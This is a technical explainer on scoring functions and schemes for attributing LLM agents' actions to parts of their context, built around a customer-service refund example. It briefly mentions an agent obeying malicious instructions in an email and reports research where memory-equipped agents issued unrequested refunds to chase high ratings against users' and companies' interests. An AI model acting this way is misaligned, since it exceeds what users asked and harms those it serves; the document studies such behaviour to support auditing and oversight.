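# Scoring functions for attributing a model's decisions to its context: log-likelihood, embedding similarity and reward models

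## What does a scoring function measure when an action is attributed to its context?

Context attribution traces a language model's output back to the parts of its input that led to it. Researchers first studied this problem for written answers, such as a sentence about a set of news articles given as input. They now also study it for agents, which are programs built on language models that send messages, query databases and issue payments, and whose operators may need to know why a particular action occurred. Many attribution methods compare how well different versions of the context, some with a part missing, support the action. A scoring function expresses that support as a number. The number can be a log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the exact text of the action. It can be a similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that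 represent texts so that texts with related meanings lie close together. It can also be the output of a reward model, which is trained to score how good or appropriate an output is in its context. These scores measure different things, so what an attribution is evidence of depends on which score is used.

### Agents, trajectories and target actions

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from the longer text. The text available to the model at a given step is its context. The record of the whole run is the trajectory.

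In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the history at step $t$ as $H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. Each $o$ is an observation, such as a user request or the result of a tool call, and each $a$ is something the agent produced. They split the trajectory into components, one per observation or action, and label each as a user message, a thought, a tool call, an observation or a memory. The last component is the target action, the recorded output that the attribution has to explain, and any earlier component can receive credit for it.

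How the context is divided into components is a convention, and it affects how credit is assigned. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, treat a tool call and its result as one component because they form a single exchange with the environment. Suppose an agent opens an email that contains malicious instructions and then obeys them. Under the division that Qian and colleagues use, the email can receive credit separately from the decision to open it, whereas in the Chen benchmark the two share one score. Otherwise the definitions agree. Chen and colleagues describe attribution as a ranking problem, in which a method scores each earlier component and a higher score means a stronger estimated contribution to the target. Their benchmark includes ordinary successful actions and safety refusals as well as unsafe actions, so the task covers more than finding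 mistakes.

A single action can also bundle several decisions. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a booking. The decision to call the cancellation tool comes from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number in the call comes from the customer's original request. A method that returns one ranking for the whole action mixes the sources of these decisions, so an auditor who wants to know why the agent cancelled may get the message that only supplied the number. Liu and colleagues therefore make the auditor's question part of the input. They claim only that an attribution identifies the basis of an action in the visible record, not the computation inside the model.

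### The refund case

Qian and colleagues motivate their method with a customer service example. A user asks for an update on a delayed parcel. The agent's memory, a store of notes from past interactions that the software adds to the context, includes a record that refunds earned high ratings. The agent issues a refund, which the user didn't request. The run contains no error, since the tool call succeeds and the customer may well be pleased. Older failure attribution methods would find nothing here, because they search unsuccessful runs for the faulty step. The user's message and the memory entry are the components, and the refund call is the target action. A real trajectory would have more components, such as the company's refund policy and the agent's own reasoning before the call.

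The case is an illustration and does not appear in any of the eight trajectories on which Qian and colleagues tested their method. The evidence for it comes from an earlier paper with some of the same authors, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025). That paper simulated 100 rounds of interaction between a service agent and its users, and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it deteriorated abruptly. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with high ratings. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark of memory risks, lists similar faults, including an agent that gives the full refund meant for lost parcels to customers who had signed for theirs.

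Shao and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment, with 40 hand-written cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the historically rewarded action against the interests of users or the company in more than 60% of cases when the context contained records of past successes. No model did so without memory. This is good evidence that such memories can cause these actions, but it does not establish which entry caused a particular refund in a particular run, which is what attribution is meant to do.

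### Where the three-way choice comes from

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named context attribution and defined it formally. It distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the parts of a context that caused a model to generate a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the parts that support or imply the statement. The two differ when a model misreads a passage and generates a false statement. A corroborative method may return nothing, because nothing in the context supports the statement, while a contributive method should return the misread passage. ContextCite uses contributive attribution and tests whether deleting a passage substantially lowers the probability of the response, as it should if the passage led to that response. If the model drew on knowledge from its training instead, no passage should receive credit.

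Qian and colleagues applied this idea to agents in January 2026. They reveal the trajectory to the model one component at a time and record the log-likelihood of the target action after each addition. They say the procedure does not depend on this particular score and suggest two alternatives, which they leave to future work. One is the embedding similarity between the growing context and the action, which would focus on the action's meaning instead of its exact tokens. The other, for safety-critical settings, is a reward model that rates how appropriate the action is given the history so far.

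Any function that maps a context and an action to a number will fit into the attribution procedure. Log-likelihood, embedding similarity and reward models are interchangeable in this sense, and the choice among them began as a remark to that effect. But this doesn't establish whether the numbers they produce can serve the same purpose.

### Score and scheme

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) examined 26 methods for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models and found that three independent choices define each one: how to remove a part of the input, what model behaviour to measure, and how to condense the measurements into credit for each part. For a language model, removal can mean deleting the text, as in ContextCite, or replacing it with a placeholder. The scoring function corresponds to the measured behaviour, and the attribution scheme is the rule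 for condensing the measurements. A phrase such as "log-likelihood attribution" therefore specifies only one of the three choices.

Let $D = \{1, \dots, d\}$ be the candidate components in order of occurrence, and let $u(S)$ be the score of the target action when the context contains only the components in $S$, in their original order. The four schemes below work for any $u$.

**Prefix gain** is the change in score when a component joins those that came before it:

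$$g_i = u(\{1,\dots,i\}) - u(\{1,\dots,i-1\}).$$

Qian and colleagues call this quantity the temporal gain. It follows the order in which information reached the agent, which they consider essential because tool calls, memory updates and reasoning steps build on one another. It also takes little compute, since one pass through the trajectory yields a gain for every component. One weakness is that the first component's gain requires a score for an empty context; Qian and colleagues define the gain only from the second component onward. A larger weakness is that credit depends on position, so a component that repeats earlier information gets little credit even if that information was decisive.

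**Leave-one-out drop** is the fall in score when one component disappears from the full context:

$$\ell_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Removing one component at a time is the most direct way to test whether the action would still have had support without it. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of components. The main defect, as Covert and colleagues point out, is that when several components carry overlapping information, removing any one of them changes little, so all of them may receive almost no credit even though they matter a great deal together.

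**A linear surrogate** replaces $u$ with a simple approximation. The method draws random subsets of the components, scores the action under each, and fits

$$\hat{u}(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i,$$

where the weight $w_i$ becomes the credit for component $i$. ContextCite does this with sentences as the parts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues observed that a generated statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences, so they fit the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero. In one of their examples 32 random deletions sufficed for a context of 98 sentences, fewer than leave-one-out would need. They fit the weights to the log-odds of the response, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, because a raw probability cannot leave the range from 0 to 1 and a sum of weights can. A different score would call for its own decision about scale.

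**Shapley values** come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. The credit for component $i$ is a weighted average of what it adds to every possible subset of the others:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big).$$

Equivalently, the Shapley value of component $i$ is its mean gain over every possible order in which the components can enter. Prefix gain is its gain in the one order that actually occurred. Shapley values add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, components with identical contributions receive identical credit, and a component that never changes the score receives none. Exact calculation requires a score for all $2^d$ subsets, so practical versions rely on sampling. For agents, many subsets also describe contexts that could never have arisen, such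 as one that contains the result of a tool call without the call.

A made-up example with two components, A followed by B, and a score of either 0 or 1 shows the differences. In the first case, either component alone is enough to bring the score to 1, while in the second, the score is 1 only when both are present.

| Scheme | Credit to A and B if either suffices | Credit to A and B if the action needs both |
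|---|---|---|
| Prefix gain | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Leave-one-out drop | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Linear surrogate (all subsets, no penalty) | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

The surrogate and the Shapley value agree here only because there are two components. If an action needs three components together, the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit and the surrogate gives each a quarter, so the surrogate's scores no longer add up to the total. Both columns have counterparts in the refund case. If the memory held two entries that each recorded a rewarded refund, leave-one-out could give neither any credit. The refund may well have needed both a complaint and a habit of responding with money, and prefix gain would then credit whichever entered the context later.

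The scheme also affects results in practice. Liu and colleagues ran several schemes as baselines on the same small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-2B. Leave-one-out ranked the annotated source first for 45% of auditing questions, compared with 26% for prefix gain. A poor result for one combination of score and scheme is therefore weak evidence against the score.

### Three scores, three questions

Even when the scheme is fixed, the scores measure different things. One example is prefix gain for the refund case, assuming the user's message enters the context before the memory entry.

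Log-likelihood measures whether the memory entry made the action more probable. It compares the probability of the exact refund call given the user's message alone with its probability given both the message and the entry. A large rise is evidence of influence, meaning an effect of the component on what the model did, but not evidence that the effect was improper. A customer's request for a refund that the policy entitled them to would presumably have raised the probability as well. The result describes the model used to compute the probabilities, which matters when that model is a proxy for the one that acted.

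Embedding similarity measures whether the context and the action are about the same thing. The refund call and the memory entry both concern refunds, whereas the user's message concerns a delivery, so adding the entry would probably make the context more similar to the action. That would match the suspected cause, but it would not reflect the agent's behaviour, because the embedding model compares two texts without using the acting model. A policy stating that delayed parcels do *not* qualify for a refund is also about refunds and might score just as well. ContextCite includes a similar baseline that compares each sentence separately with the generated statement and removes nothing, whereas Qian and colleagues propose comparing the action with the accumulated context.

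A reward model measures whether the memory entry makes the refund appropriate. This is close to measuring whether the user or the governing policy authorized the action, regardless of what caused it. The result depends on what the reward model learned to score highly. If it learned to apply company policy, the entry should get no credit, since high ratings in the past do not entitle anyone to a refund now. If it learned to predict customer satisfaction, it might rate the refund highly even without the entry, so the entry would again get little credit. A policy clause allowing refunds for late parcels could get a lot of credit even if it had no effect on the agent.

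A reviewer may learn more from the scores together than from any one of them. An audit should catch actions like a refund that memory made far more probable but that nothing in the context made appropriate. This pattern is still a prediction from the definitions of the scores, since Qian and colleagues computed only log-likelihood, and on other cases.

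## How does log-likelihood measure support for an action?

To compute a log-likelihood, a reviewer does not ask the model to act again. The model receives a context followed by the recorded action, and at each position in the action the reviewer keeps the probability of the token that the agent actually wrote. For an action $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_K$ and a context $C$, the score is

$$\log p(a \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(a_k \mid C, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1}).$$

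An action's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The resulting score is never positive, and it is closer to zero for more probable actions. Computing it requires access to token probabilities, which often means using a proxy for the model that acted.

Each token's probability depends on the recorded tokens before it, even if the model would have been unlikely to write them. For example, suppose the refund call has three tokens: the tool name, the order number and the amount. The probabilities below are invented, and all logarithms are natural.

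| Part of the call | Probability without the memory entry | Probability with it | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.40 |
| Order number | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Amount | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Whole call | 0.0171 | 0.513 | 3.40 |

The log-likelihood rises from −4.07 to −0.67, a gain of $\ln 30 \approx 3.40$. All of the gain comes from the tool name, because once the call has begun as a refund, the order number and the amount are easy to predict with or without the memory entry.

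The difference between two log-likelihoods is the logarithm of a ratio, so the gain of 3.40 means that the entry made the call thirty times as probable. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.003 gives the same gain, but the agent would still almost never issue the refund. A reviewer therefore needs the two scores as well as their difference to tell how probable the call became.

### Prefix gain, Drop and Hold

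Qian and colleagues use the log-likelihood at two levels of detail. For whole components they use it as the score in the prefix gain of the target action $a_T$:

$$g_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}).$$

If the memory entry is the last component before the call, its prefix gain is the 3.40 in the table. A component that makes the action less probable has a negative gain.

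They then look for the decisive sentence inside a component with a high gain. Let $C$ now stand for the context up to and including that component, and let $s$ be one of the component's sentences. Two quantities describe it:

$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid C) - \log p(a_T \mid C \setminus s),$$

$$\mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C).$$

Drop is a leave-one-out drop for a single sentence, and it is large if the action needs the sentence. Hold compares the sentence alone with the whole context, and it is high if the sentence is enough to support the action without the rest. Qian and colleagues rank sentences by the sum of the two. The term for the full context appears once with each sign, so it cancels:

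$$\mathrm{Drop}(s) + \mathrm{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid C \setminus s).$$

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) point out the cancellation in *SelfCite*, a method for teaching language models to cite their sources, and use the shorter formula directly. This formula gives the same ranking, because the full-context term is the same for every sentence in the component, but it changes what the score means. Three kinds of sentence illustrate the change, for an action with probability 0.5 in its context and 0.05 without the relevant evidence (the numbers are again invented).

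| Sentence | Probability given the sentence alone | Probability without the sentence | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two, either of which suffices | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two, both of which the action needs | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.30 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

The sum ranks the relevant sentences above the irrelevant one in both situations, which is an advantage over leave-one-out. Drop alone would fail when either sentence suffices, and Hold alone would fail when the action needs both. However, a sum of zero does not mean "no influence", and the sum cannot distinguish a redundant sentence from an indispensable one. An audit report that gave Drop and Hold separately would keep that information.

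Chuang and colleagues tested Drop and Hold, separately and together, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. Their model proposed up to ten citations for each statement in an answer, and they used a score to pick one. Citation F1, which combines the precision and recall of the citations, rose from 64.1 to 66.6 with Drop, 67.0 with Hold and 68.8 with both. Always picking the longest citation raised it to 65.1, so length may explain a little of the improvement. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement, not whether they caused the model to write it.

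The phrase "given the sentence alone" can also mean different things. Chuang and colleagues keep the user's question and the earlier part of the answer in place when they isolate a citation, while Qian and colleagues define Hold with only the sentence in the context. For a tool call the difference could be large, since a model without its tool descriptions is unlikely to write a call in the right format, whatever the sentence contains. Removal can also be defined in more than one way. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same log ratio as Drop for single tokens of a prompt, but it keeps the removed token's position and allows any token in the vocabulary to fill it.

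### Sum or mean over tokens

Many implementations divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. In the refund example, this reduces the gain from 3.40 to 1.13. If the same call had 30 tokens and the memory entry affected only one of them, the mean gain would be 0.11, even though the entry would still make the call thirty times as probable. The other 29 tokens, made up of order numbers, brackets and field names, would lower the average.

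The sum of an action's token log-probabilities is a better measure of its log-likelihood than their mean. *CollabFlow* (2026), a paper on how agents learn to collaborate, proves this for action strings. Its example has two actions of two tokens each, both with probability ½. If the mean replaces the sum, the "probabilities" recovered from it add up to $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1. The proof assumes that each action has only one encoding and that the string includes the symbol that ends it. Without that symbol, if the model writes numbers digit by digit, the probability of a refund of 5 would include the probability of a refund of 50.

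The reason to use the mean is that a sum tends to grow with length. If a component makes each token of a 300-token message 1% more probable, the sum rises by 2.99, nearly as much as in the refund example, although no single token has become much more probable. But averaging can overcorrect. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tested language models on subject-verb agreement with verbs whose singular form takes two tokens and whose plural takes one. After the early stages of training, the singular always had the higher mean log-probability, probably because the second token is easy to predict from the first and raises the average, as in the refund call.

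The choice between a sum and a mean doesn't affect how the components of one action rank, because the mean divides all their scores by the same number. It does matter when a reviewer sets a threshold or compares different actions. Published practice is mixed. Qian and colleagues write all their formulas as sums, whereas Chen and colleagues define prefix gain with a sum and leave-one-out with a mean, so the sizes of these two scores are not comparable even for the same action.

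*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports an example in which an agent with seven tools produced the answer 111.86, which took seven tokens. The mean log-likelihood of the answer was −0.13 with all the tools and −2.69 without the document retrieval tool, a drop of 2.555 per token. Over seven tokens this adds up to about 17.9, so the tool made the answer nearly 60 million times as probable. The mean obscures little of the effect here because the evidence determines most of the digits. It would obscure more in a refund call, where only one token depends on the memory.

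The example also shows how precise such scores are. The run log had recorded a drop of 2.640 for the same tool. For another tool, it had recorded 1.028, while the later calculation gave 1.125. The prompt and answer tokens were the same, but the software and hardware differed. A decisive token in a 30-token call would produce a mean gain about as large as these discrepancies. Numerical noise may well average out over more tokens, but a threshold near 0.1 would be hard to defend.

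A reviewer can avoid much of the problem by keeping the change for each token. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robots controlled by systems similar to language models, computes both the mean and the maximum of the negative log-probabilities in an action. The maximum identifies the least probable token. These scores measure uncertainty rather than attribution, but taking the maximum would also work on gains. In the refund call, the largest change would be 3.40 whether the call had three tokens or thirty.

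### Log-probability or log-odds

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al.) fits its surrogate to the log-odds of the response, but its leave-one-out baseline uses the drop in log-probability. The two scales hardly differ for long answers, because the probability $p$ of the whole answer is tiny, which makes the denominator in $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ almost exactly 1.

Tool calls can be short and nearly certain, and gains in log-probability and log-odds then differ substantially. In the refund example, the gain is 4.10 in log-odds and 3.40 in log-probability. If a component raises the probability of an action from 0.90 to 0.99, the gain is 0.10 in log-probability but 2.40 in log-odds. Log-probability gives little credit to a component that makes a likely action nearly certain, while log-odds can give it a lot. Both scales are valid, but log-probability reflects only how many times more probable the action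 became, while log-odds also reflects how much less probable everything else became.

The choice of score can also make methods harder to compare. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme that uses earlier results to decide which subset of the context to test next. They use mean log-probability for their own scheme and for an approximation of Shapley values, and note that the official ContextCite code uses a logit-based score. With 40 model calls per HotpotQA question, removing the sentence that each method ranked first lowered the log-probability of the answer by 0.521 for their scheme, 0.475 for the Shapley approximation and 0.429 for ContextCite. The comparison with the Shapley approximation is cleaner because both methods used the same score. ContextCite differed in both score and scheme, and was fitted to a different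 quantity from the one tested.

### The whole call or one argument

A log-likelihood need not cover the whole action. Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a selected span $r_i, \dots, r_j$ of a response by the probability of that span given the context, the question $Q$ and the response so far:

$$p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

For the refund call, a reviewer could score the tool name to find out why the agent chose a refund, and the amount to find out where the figure came from. With the invented numbers, the memory entry has a gain of 3.40 for the tool name and none for the amount. The second result doesn't show that the memory had no part in the payment, because the tool name comes before the amount, so the amount's score takes the decision to refund as given. A reviewer could split the cancellation by Liu and colleagues' airline agent in the same way.

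*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) measures the choice of tool directly from the model's token probabilities. Its agent can either reply or call one of 16 tools. The next-token distribution gives the probability of starting a tool call, and the probabilities of the tool names divide that probability among the 16 tools. The paper also scores a string twice, once given only the tool schema (the formal description of what the tool accepts) and once given the whole history. The difference between the two scores measures what the history adds, since a string can fit the schema perfectly and still be improbable given the user's messages and the earlier tool results. The schema could also replace the empty context as the starting point for prefix gain.

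The recorded text may be only one of several ways to write the same action. A refund of 40 and a refund of 40.00 have the same effect, as do two calls that list the same arguments in a different order. *Agent Behavior Maps*, a 2026 paper on predicting what agents would do without running them, defines the probability of an action as the sum of the probabilities of all token sequences that amount to it. If software allows only valid tool calls, it also sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Attribution methods usually score only the recorded string, so a memory entry that led the agent to write "40.00" instead of "40" would raise the string's probability even if the decision to refund had not changed.

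### The recorded action or a contrast

Some components, such as the descriptions of the agent's tools, raise the probability of many actions at once. Suppose the descriptions raise the probability of the refund call from 0.001 to 0.02 and the probability of a call that looks up the parcel from 0.045 to 0.90. The refund then has a gain of $\ln 20 \approx 3.00$, close to the gain from the memory entry, but the descriptions don't explain why the agent chose a refund over a lookup, because they multiply both probabilities by 20.

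A contrastive target solves this by scoring the recorded action $a$ against an alternative $\bar a$:

$$\log p(a \mid C) - \log p(\bar a \mid C).$$

The tool descriptions score zero on this measure because they multiply both probabilities by 20. If the memory entry then raises the probability of the refund from 0.02 to 0.60 and lowers that of the lookup from 0.90 to 0.35, the entry scores 4.35. The drawback is that the score depends on the alternative. A component that explains why the agent issued a refund instead of looking up the parcel may not explain why it issued a refund instead of offering a voucher.

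Liu and colleagues derive the alternative from the auditor's question. If the question concerns a reservation number, for example, the alternative describes the agent going ahead without committing to that number. They present the recorded action and the alternative to a small model as two labelled options and measure the margin between the labels' logits, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. They then swap the labels and average the two margins to reduce any bias toward one label. They use gradients, rather than removing components, to estimate how sensitive the margin is to each token of the history.

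When Liu and colleagues added this contrast to a plain gradient method, the mean reciprocal rank of the annotated source rose by 9 to 13 points out of 100 on three small models. (Reciprocal rank is 1 if the method ranks the source first, ½ if second, and so on.) Some of the improvement may come from the auditor's question, which the plain method did not use. The wording of the alternative also affects accuracy. On ATBench, a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, a contrast between diagnostic statements identified the source of the risk in 42.9% of cases, versus 39.4% for the original contrast.

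### Comparing whole distributions

Log-likelihood uses one probability at each position and discards the rest of the distribution. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use all of it. They feed the recorded response to the model with the full context and again with one sentence removed. At each token they compare the two next-token distributions, $P$ and $Q$, by their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

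$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.69, if they have no token in common. The score of the removed sentence is the sum of the divergences for all the tokens of the response.

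In the refund example, suppose the tool name can be a refund, a lookup or something else. The probabilities are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 with the memory entry, and 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08 without it, so the divergence is about 0.24. The upper limit prevents a single token from dominating the score, which can happen with log-likelihood when removing a sentence makes a token almost impossible. Li and colleagues prefer this measure to the better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence for this reason. But the limit applies only to single tokens, so the total still tends to grow with the length of the response.

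In their examples, the divergence is concentrated at the tokens that depend on the context. For the response "A mosquito has two wings", the divergence was highest at "two" when they removed a sentence that mentions a pair of wings. Across their tests, the method identified the annotated sentence more often than the baselines, by about 10.7% on average. The baselines were ContextCite and two methods based on the model's internal signals. They did not include a plain leave-one-out drop in log-likelihood, so the result does not establish that using the whole distribution improves on using only the recorded token.

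The divergence is symmetric and has no sign, which is a disadvantage when reviewing agents. In the refund case, suppose a policy clause against refunds had lowered the probability of the call from 0.60 to 0.02, with the probabilities of the lookup and everything else also changing in reverse. The clause would have the same divergence as the memory entry, 0.24, but its log-likelihood gain would be −3.40. If the agent issued the refund anyway, a ranking by divergence could place the clause it violated next to the memory entry that prompted the refund.

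## When does log-likelihood point to the wrong part of the context?

A reviewer can compute every log-likelihood correctly and still blame the wrong component. Sometimes the score is at fault, because the probability of an exact text is a poor measure of what the reviewer wants to know. In other cases, the scheme compares unsuitable versions of the context, and a different score computed on the same versions would go wrong in much the same way. Switching to embedding similarity or a reward model can fix only the first problem.

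### Redundant components

Suppose an agent's memory holds two entries, A and B, that each record a rewarded refund. The refund call has probability 0.01 with neither entry in the context, 0.90 with only one of them and 0.91 with both. Together the entries raise the call's log-likelihood by $\ln 91 \approx 4.51$, but the schemes divide this rise very differently.

| Scheme | Calculation for A | Credit to A | Credit to B |
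|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out drop | $\ln(0.91/0.90)$ | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Prefix gain, A first | $\ln(0.90/0.01)$ | 4.50 | 0.011 |
| Shapley value | $\tfrac{1}{2}(4.50 + 0.011)$ | 2.26 | 2.26 |

Leave-one-out suggests that memory had almost no effect on the refund. Prefix gain credits A and not B, and would do the opposite if B had come first. Shapley values credit the two entries equally and add up to 4.51, but they are easy to misread because a value of 2.26 corresponds to making the call about 10 times as probable, whereas either entry alone makes it 90 times as probable. Adding more copies reduces each one's share. If ten entries shared the same 4.51, each would get 0.45 and rank below an unrelated component that only doubled the probability of the call.

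The leave-one-out scheme is at fault here, because switching to log-odds raises the drop only to 0.12, out of a total of 6.91. Leave-one-out also fails with a score unrelated to likelihood in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which divides credit among cooperating agents. It gave no credit when each agent had a clone that could supply the same logical support.

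Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the problem in long documents, which often state a fact in a chart and again in the text or a summary. They covered the location that a benchmark lists as the source, then every location they had found, and checked whether four models still answered correctly. Between 76% and 94% of the originally correct answers stayed correct when they covered the listed source, but only 20–53% did when they covered every copy. For 41–56% of the answers, testing the listed source alone would have missed the dependence on the fact. These rates come from only 25 to 32 answers per model, all with a copy in the input, so they don't measure how often such copies occur.

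Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models. The listed source had an average rank of 2.7 without copies in the input and 13.0 with them, and its score fell to about a third. ContextCite had split the credit among the copies, which together received roughly what a single source would have received.

One remedy is to remove the copies as a group, which gives the two entries in the refund example a joint drop of 4.51. The copies have to be found first. Yuan and colleagues had a model check which passages stated the same fact, and for three of the models this achieved 78% of the effect of using human-reviewed annotations. Matching memory entries may well be harder, since records of two different refunds can lead the model into the same habit without stating the same fact. Removing a group also shows only that the model depended on what the copies share, not which copy it used.

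A reviewer with enough compute can also use Shapley values. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses attribution to decide what to delete from a context, found them more accurate and robust than leave-one-out, though leave-one-out was a reasonable choice when compute was limited.

### What the model already knows

Training can give a model the same information as a component of its context, and no attribution scheme can remove that information by editing the context. Suppose the refund call has probability 0.90 with an empty context and 0.91 with only a policy clause that allows refunds. The clause gets a credit of 0.011 under leave-one-out, prefix gain and Shapley values. Grouping components that contain the same information doesn't help either, because the other copy is in the model's weights.

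If a reviewer wants to know what changed the agent's behaviour, the low credit is correct, and it agrees with the definition that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use. But the reviewer would be wrong to conclude from it that the clause is irrelevant to the refund.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by controlling what the models knew. They fine-tuned three open-weight models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B) on cybersecurity texts and compared attributions before and after. Their dataset has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from held-out texts. They tested four methods: ContextCite; AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out; *TracLLM* (2025), which searches long contexts for influential passages; and TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal representations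 instead of the probability of its output.

If a method measured only how well each passage supports the answer, its ranking should have stayed the same after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and the top positions count most, agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33, so the lowest results are barely better than chance. Some of the disagreement may come from random sampling within the methods or from other effects of fine-tuning, but the three methods that use log-probability also gave lower scores after fine-tuning, as expected.

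TokenShapley's scores hardly changed, but its rankings were no more stable than ContextCite's, with agreement of 0.42 to 0.46. Using a different score may therefore not solve the problem.

Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages overlapped with the fine-tuning texts. They assumed that a relevant passage with a low score covered something the model already knew. Their best result was 52% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. One possible reason is that the passages repeated each other. Before fine-tuning, giving Qwen3 32B only the passage that ContextCite ranked first recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context, but removing that passage lost only 7%. The other passages evidently supplied much of the same help, so a low score could mean either that the model knew the material or that another passage repeated it.

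Reporting the score for the empty context would help to separate these explanations for an action as a whole. A high probability without context suggests prior knowledge, while a low probability combined with small leave-one-out drops suggests redundancy. The empty-context score would not identify which component overlaps with the model's training. Trinh and colleagues included a no-context baseline in their rules for ContextCite and TracLLM, but accuracy stayed near chance.

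A different approach is to train a classifier to recognise whether an answer came from the context or from training. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) did this in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*. When either source would have sufficed, their classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. If those attributions are right, models often use a component of the context whose removal would have made little difference. However, the figure depends on the classifier's accuracy, and the classifier performed worse when the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage.

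### Saturation near certainty

Once an action has probability 0.99, adding another component to the context can raise its log-probability by at most about 0.01, even if that component strongly supports the action. The resulting low scores resemble those of redundant components, but they can occur even when the components have nothing in common.

Suppose a customer's complaint and a manager's instruction are independent reasons for a refund. Without either reason, the refund has probability 0.10, and each reason multiplies the odds of a refund by 100. The table compares this case with the two redundant memory entries.

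| Case | Probability with neither, either and both | Leave-one-out drop in log-probability | Leave-one-out drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant entries | 0.01, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| Independent reasons | 0.10, 0.917, 0.999 | 0.085 | 4.61 |

For the independent reasons, log-odds recovers the full factor of 100, since $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$. Saturation is therefore a fault of the score, and changing the scale fixes it in this example. However, a rise from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.30 to the log-odds, about as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91, though the agent would almost always act at either 0.999 or 0.9999. Numerical error also matters more. At a probability of 0.999, an error of 0.0005 can shift the log-odds by 0.69.

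The case for log-odds here is an argument, not an experimental result. It assumes that independent reasons multiply the odds, and a language model need not combine them that way.

### Probability split among equivalent wordings

The probability of a recorded action depends on what the agent decided to do and on how it wrote the decision down. Let $M$ be the set of all texts with the same effect as the recorded action $a$. Then

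$$\log p(a \mid C) = \log p(M \mid C) + \log p(a \mid M, C).$$

The first term measures support for the decision and the second measures support for the wording, and a gain in log-likelihood combines them. Suppose a memory entry raises the total probability of a refund of 40 from 0.05 to 0.60. Without the entry, the agent would always write the amount as "40.00". With it, "40.00" still has probability 0.05 and "40" has the remaining 0.55. If the agent writes "40.00", the entry scores zero even though it made the refund 12 times as probable, because the log-probability of the decision rises by 2.48 and that of the wording given the decision falls by the same amount.

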